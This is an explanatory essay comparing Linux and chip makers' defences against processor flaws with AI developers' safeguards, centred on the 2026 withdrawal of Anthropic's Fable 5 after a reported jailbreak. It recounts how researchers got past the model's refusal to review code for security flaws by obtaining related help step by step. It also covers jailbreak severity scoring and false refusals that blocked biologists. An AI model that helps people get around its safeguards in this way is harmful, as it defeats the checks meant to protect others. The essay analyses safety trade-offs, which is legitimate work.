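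The extra computation needed for AI safeguards has fallen faster than the slowdown from processor defences did. Anthropic's safeguards added 23.7% in one paper and about 1% in another published a year later, while the slowdown on the LEBench benchmark took several generations of chips to fall by a similar factor. The processor slowdown fell because Intel removed the cause of Meltdown from its new chips, so Linux could drop the defence on them. Anthropic still has to screen for jailbreaks because they still exist, but it found a way to do so with less computation.

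False refusals have not fallen as steadily. In the like-for-like comparison of Anthropic's systems, the refusal rate dropped by about a third. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a stronger model with a wider safety margin, and biologists could hardly use it to discuss biology until the company narrowed the block. The same could happen with each large increase in capability, much as each serious new processor flaw has led to a new slowdown on chips people already owned.

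Isolation may reduce task success less as models improve. Stronger models had a smaller drop under CaMeL, at least in tests that left out its rules about where data may go.

An average refusal rate across all users cannot show whether the legitimate users who are refused most often are now refused less. A developer could halve its published rate by adding many harmless conversations about cooking to its traffic, without helping one biologist. Separate rates for biology and security work, measured among users whose identity the company has checked, would be much more informative. Behrens and colleagues learned that the slowdown from processor defenses had moved from the operating system to the browser only because they tested the two separately.

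## Which flaws were patched and which were left open

Every mitigation has some drawback for legitimate users, so defenders have knowingly left some flaws open. Security engineers call the danger they accept residual risk. Linux offers some of the clearest examples, because its developers publish their default settings and often explain them.

In *The Linux Kernel threat model*, a page of the kernel's documentation, the developers promise that one ordinary user cannot read another's private data, provided that the hardware works as specified. If the processor itself leaks data, they promise only to do their best to reduce the openings or "elevate the cost of an attack". They don't treat a leak as a vulnerability if exploiting it takes so many attempts, perhaps billions, that ordinary monitoring would notice long before the attack succeeded. The same applies if the attack costs vastly more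 than the attacker could gain, such as $50,000 to steal something worth $50. The developers still fix such problems where they reasonably can, but handle them as ordinary bugs.

### Speculative Store Bypass

None of the defences the V8 team thought of stopped Variant 4, also known as Speculative Store Bypass. The attack exploits the processor's prediction that a read does not depend on an earlier, unfinished write. If a program overwrites a password with zeros and then reads the same location, it should get zeros, but the processor may briefly work with the password before it detects the error.

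Chip makers provide a setting that makes such reads wait. Reported slowdowns from this setting range from 8% in 2018 to 34% measured in 2022, though the two figures may describe different kinds of program. If every job took 34% longer, a company would need 134 servers to do the work of 100. The attack is also hard to carry out. The victim has to write to a location and read it again almost immediately, the old contents have to be secret, and the next instructions have to leave a trace of that secret that the attacker can measure.

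Linux therefore leaves the setting off unless a program asks for it. A kernel patch note in *Kernel Hardening*, a discussion on the forum of the privacy-focused operating system Whonix, confirms that there is no mitigation by default. This leaves the decision to the people who know the program best. A browser maker has good reason to consider the setting because browsers run strangers' scripts, while a weather forecaster whose program handles no secrets would only lose speed by turning it on. But a program stays exposed if its developers have never heard of the flaw.

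### Hyperthreading

Many processors can run two programs on one core at the same time, which Intel calls hyperthreading. When one program waits for memory, the other can use the idle parts of the core. The two programs share the core's nearest cache. On some Intel chips, a Meltdown-type flaw called L1 Terminal Fault lets a malicious virtual machine read data that the program sharing its core has brought into this cache, as the kernel developers explain in *L1TF*. That program may belong to another customer or to the host.

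Clearing the cache whenever the processor switches programs does not solve this, because the attacker and the victim run at the same time, with no switch between them. Turning hyperthreading off is the surest defence, but it lowers performance. By default, Linux's developers left it on and applied only partial defences. *Attack Vector Controls*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists five flaws for which full protection can require turning hyperthreading off, including Retbleed on some chips.

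Administrators can also choose a middle option called core scheduling, in which the operating system keeps programs that do not trust each other off the same core. A cloud company can give both halves of a core to one customer, so that customer cannot spy on another one using the other half. The company loses some capacity whenever that customer has only one program to run.

### Choosing protection by type of attacker

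Leaving hyperthreading on makes more sense for a laptop whose owner chose every program on it than for a server rented out to strangers. Linux's developers cannot know which kind of machine a copy of Linux will run on. In 2025 they added controls that let an administrator choose protections by type of attack instead of flaw by flaw.

| Type of attack | Attacker and target | When an administrator might switch the defences off |
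|---|---|---|
| User-to-kernel | A program attacks the operating system | Nobody runs untrusted programs on the machine |
| User-to-user | A program attacks another program | Nobody runs untrusted programs on the machine |
| Guest-to-host | A virtual machine attacks its host | The host runs no untrusted virtual machines |
| Guest-to-guest | A virtual machine attacks another | The host runs no untrusted virtual machines, or only one machine in all |
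| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine attacks its neighbour on the same core | Core scheduling already keeps strangers apart |

All five are on by default, though the last is only partly on. When researchers discover a new flaw, Linux's developers assign it to the relevant types, so an administrator who has made a choice rarely needs to revisit it. But the choice becomes dangerous if the machine's use changes, for example if a company starts renting out a server it used to keep for itself.

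Browsing the web doesn't necessarily rule out switching some protections off, even though web pages run untrusted code on almost every laptop. According to the Linux kernel documentation, researchers have generally not shown these flaws to be exploitable from inside a browser's restrictions. That finding does not extend to the browser's own memory, which browser makers defend separately.

An administrator who keeps the user-to-user defences but drops the user-to-kernel ones is only partly protected, because the kernel's memory map covers the whole machine and a program that can read the kernel's memory can read every other program's data too. Kaplan (2025), in *Document new attack vector controls*, still gives a reason for keeping the two types separate. Kernel developers control what code runs in the kernel and may find new ways to protect it, so the risk of attacks on the kernel may change.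 They don't control ordinary programs, so the risk of attacks between those will probably stay the same.

### Interrupt Injection and the vendors' responses

A decision to accept a risk depends on what people know about the attack at the time. In August 2026 the MIT researchers Trujillo and Yan showed that several defences against Spectre variant 2 shared a false assumption. These defences clean or isolate the branch predictor shortly before the kernel uses it, and their designers had assumed that nothing harmful could happen in between. The researchers' technique, Interrupt Injection, exploits that gap.

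They tested it on an AMD Zen 2 machine with a recent version of Linux and all the default defences against variant 2. According to The Hacker News (2026), it read the kernel's memory at 5.47 bytes a second with about 92% accuracy, and copied the password file in half of the attempts. MIT News reported that each attempt first needed about nine minutes to find where the operating system was in memory. In 2022, Retbleed read an AMD chip's memory roughly 700 times as fast. At the new rate, reading a gigabyte would take almost six years, but a password file is small. An attacker can do this from any program running on the machine, without special privileges, so the risk is mainly to shared computers.

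AMD repaired the flaw. The researchers told AMD and Intel about it on 5 February, and two AMD engineers wrote a Linux patch dated 2 June, two months before the public presentation. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists four generations of processors, Zen 1 to Zen 4, and attributes the problem to the way Linux implements the defence. The Hacker News found that the bulletin named neither the patch nor a Linux version that contained it, so administrators had to know the patch's title to check whether their machines were safe.

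Intel does not plan to issue additional guidance on mitigating this class of attack, which the researchers named TONTOU. In its announcement, *TONTOU* (2026), Intel gives two reasons: its existing guidance already covers the behaviour, and it has not observed a complete attack on its processors outside the laboratory. Arm also considers its existing guidance sufficient.

Trujillo and Yan see more danger than Intel does. They made the kernel mispredict on both Intel machines they tested, in 0.22% of attempts on one and 0.037% on the other, compared with 0.75% on the AMD Zen 2 machine. A misprediction does not by itself leak anything, and they did not demonstrate a leak on Intel. But they believe someone could build a full attack by combining their technique with earlier research. The Hacker News found no mention of interrupts in Intel's existing guidance, last updated in May 2025.

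A fix for Intel chips would not be simple. The researchers suggest that the operating system clean the predictor a second time, which looks workable on AMD chips. On Intel chips, according to MIT News, this could make the attack more reliable, although newer ones have an instruction that appears to help. Blocking interrupts during the gap would probably slow machines too much. Intel's decision is therefore reasonable on current evidence, but it depends heavily on nobody having shown a full attack yet. Cloudflare estimated how slow attacks on its service would be, and that estimate held only until its own researchers found a faster attack.

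### Stronger safeguards for some subjects

AI developers decide how much risk to leave in place separately for each subject, which is why AISI's experts needed far longer to break one model's defences on biological misuse than on other harmful subjects. Developers have a limited number of safety researchers, and their users will tolerate only so many refusals, so they have good reason to concentrate on the subjects where a single successful attack could do the most damage.

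When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a copy). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In other areas, the company relied more on refusal training and on reviewing past traffic for signs of misuse.

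Biology had the broadest block. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere, and harmful work in biology often resembles useful work. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months. Biologists lost access so that programmers, lawyers and others could use the model sooner. After retraining the classifier in August, Anthropic still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

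### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for vetted users. It released the model first to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that protect important software. With the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic set up two programmes through which users could apply for looser safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards for biologists and leaves all the others in place. The Cyber Verification Program loosens the cybersecurity safeguards for defensive work, at first only on less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

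This resembles choosing protections by type of attack in Linux, because each user loses only the safeguards that get in the way of legitimate work. But attackers who cannot get past the classifier may instead try to steal a vetted user's account or pass the vetting under a false identity, so the protection depends on the identity checks and the customers' own security. The benefits are also uneven, because at launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A hospital in Lyon, for example, could not get access even if it had good reasons.

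### Bounties and rapid repair

Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks in its models, and wrote when it launched Fable 5 that completely preventing universal ones is probably impossible. It says it aims to make them "sufficiently slow and costly" for the company to catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Anthropic reported that outside researchers in a bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

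A developer can't repair a flaw quickly unless it finds out about the attack. Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses, some of which had agreements that it would keep nothing. The company acknowledged that this caused problems with customers. By the launch of Fable 5.1, it had designed an alternative in which customers keep the data on cloud systems they control, and it let eligible customers use the model without any retention until the alternative was ready.

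Developers also need to decide which reports to deal with first. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four criteria roughly match the factors a calculating attacker would weigh.

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | What it changes for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives help that other tools, including weaker models, cannot | Value of success |
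| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Value of success |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and needs little skill | Cost and chance of success |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Cost of finding it |

For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak already in use against power grids or banks, the company promised to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also opened a bounty programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

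### Why released weights are different

A company that hosts its own model can protect every customer by updating a classifier once. Processor makers cannot do this. AMD's fix for Interrupt Injection, for example, protects only the machines whose owners install it. Developers of open-weight models have even less control, because people who skip a Linux update usually do so out of neglect, while someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to keep the old copy. The developer therefore has to address the remaining risk before release, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

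Open models also limit what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a hosted model. Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a post from a company that sells cybersecurity training, argues that taking one company's hosted model offline does not remove an ability that other models share, and moves demand to open-weight models. The post offers no measurements to support this, but the argument is plausible wherever an open model can do the same work. The argument became important in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

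### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Within days, a security researcher and a separate group of researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, claimed to have got past the model's safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

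Amazon took its findings to senior officials on Thursday evening. On Friday the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and a source at the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Just after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department sent an order that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

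On 26 June the government let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The interruption affected many people who had nothing to do with hacking. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model.

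### The government's case

Officials believed that the underlying model was better at hacking than any other on the market, and Anthropic's launch announcement supported this view. Only the safeguards kept this ability from the public, and a company that both sides trusted had apparently bypassed them within days. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency replied that it thought someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. If researchers at Amazon could do this, a foreign government might be able to as well.

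The order was based on this fear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Some officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

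Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that no details were given on the first call and that the company had never refused to fix anything. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

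The argument for acting at once does not depend on which account of the calls is right. Officials could not know on the first day whether the bypass was a minor gap or the start of something broader. Pausing a hosted model is reversible, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power company. Even some critics of the order accept part of this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies that there was any real jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down.

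### The critics' case

Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon, appears to have been the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report at the time. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got related help another way, doing several steps by hand.

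Moussouris objects to calling this a bypass of the guardrails. She thinks the model did ordinary defensive work, because programmers need help to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. An attacker can use the same knowledge, but she argues that no developer can remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. She compares the order with international controls on "intrusion software" agreed in 2013, which were worded so broadly that they also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. Negotiators spent years winning exemptions for these people.

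Anthropic tested whether the bypass had given Amazon's researchers help they could not have got from models other than Fable 5. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

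More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. Their letter is good evidence that defenders valued such models but weaker evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not read the report.

Other critics objected to the legal method. The Commerce Department had said in three published opinions that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and companies had relied on those opinions. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order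 nor its reasons, so outsiders could not check them.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to stop unsafe releases, but it asked for a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, halt new releases by every leading developer. That follows if Anthropic is right that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks.

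### How strong the evidence is

Part of the dispute arose because officials were asking whether someone could get past the safeguards, while Anthropic and Moussouris were asking whether this gave an attacker any new ability. Amazon's researchers had already got past the safeguards at least once. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that people could easily get the same results from other models, according to Fortune (2026). The company meant to reassure them, but a simple bypass was probably more worrying than a difficult one to someone who already doubted the safeguards.

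The Amazon bypass would score very low on capability gain on the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed. A simple technique could still score high on ease and discoverability, but the other criteria matter little without some capability gain. The published evidence therefore favours the critics' view of what the Amazon report showed.

However, most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparison with other models and gave Moussouris the report. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the model's full hacking abilities, which contradicts both Anthropic's account and Moussouris's. If the NSA had evidence of such a workaround, the government's case would be much stronger than it looks from outside. But Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards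 from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is hard to reconcile with a complete bypass.

### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, and attackers can often rework a blocked jailbreak.

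The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and the system passed these to Opus 4.8. This partly supports Moussouris's warning that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. Programmers got a worse service in exchange for protection against something that several other models would do anyway, according to Anthropic's own tests. They also got the model back, which might not have happened without the change.

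Anthropic agreed to work with officials on procedures for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. By then, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Isaac Harris, who directs a nonprofit on AI and national security, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer guardrails. An order to an American company does not affect copies of a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

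Anthropic loosened the safeguards again with Fable 5.1 in September. Users may now ask the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which was the main behaviour at issue in June. The system still passes several riskier tasks to older models, including writing code that exploits a flaw, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards in an average session.
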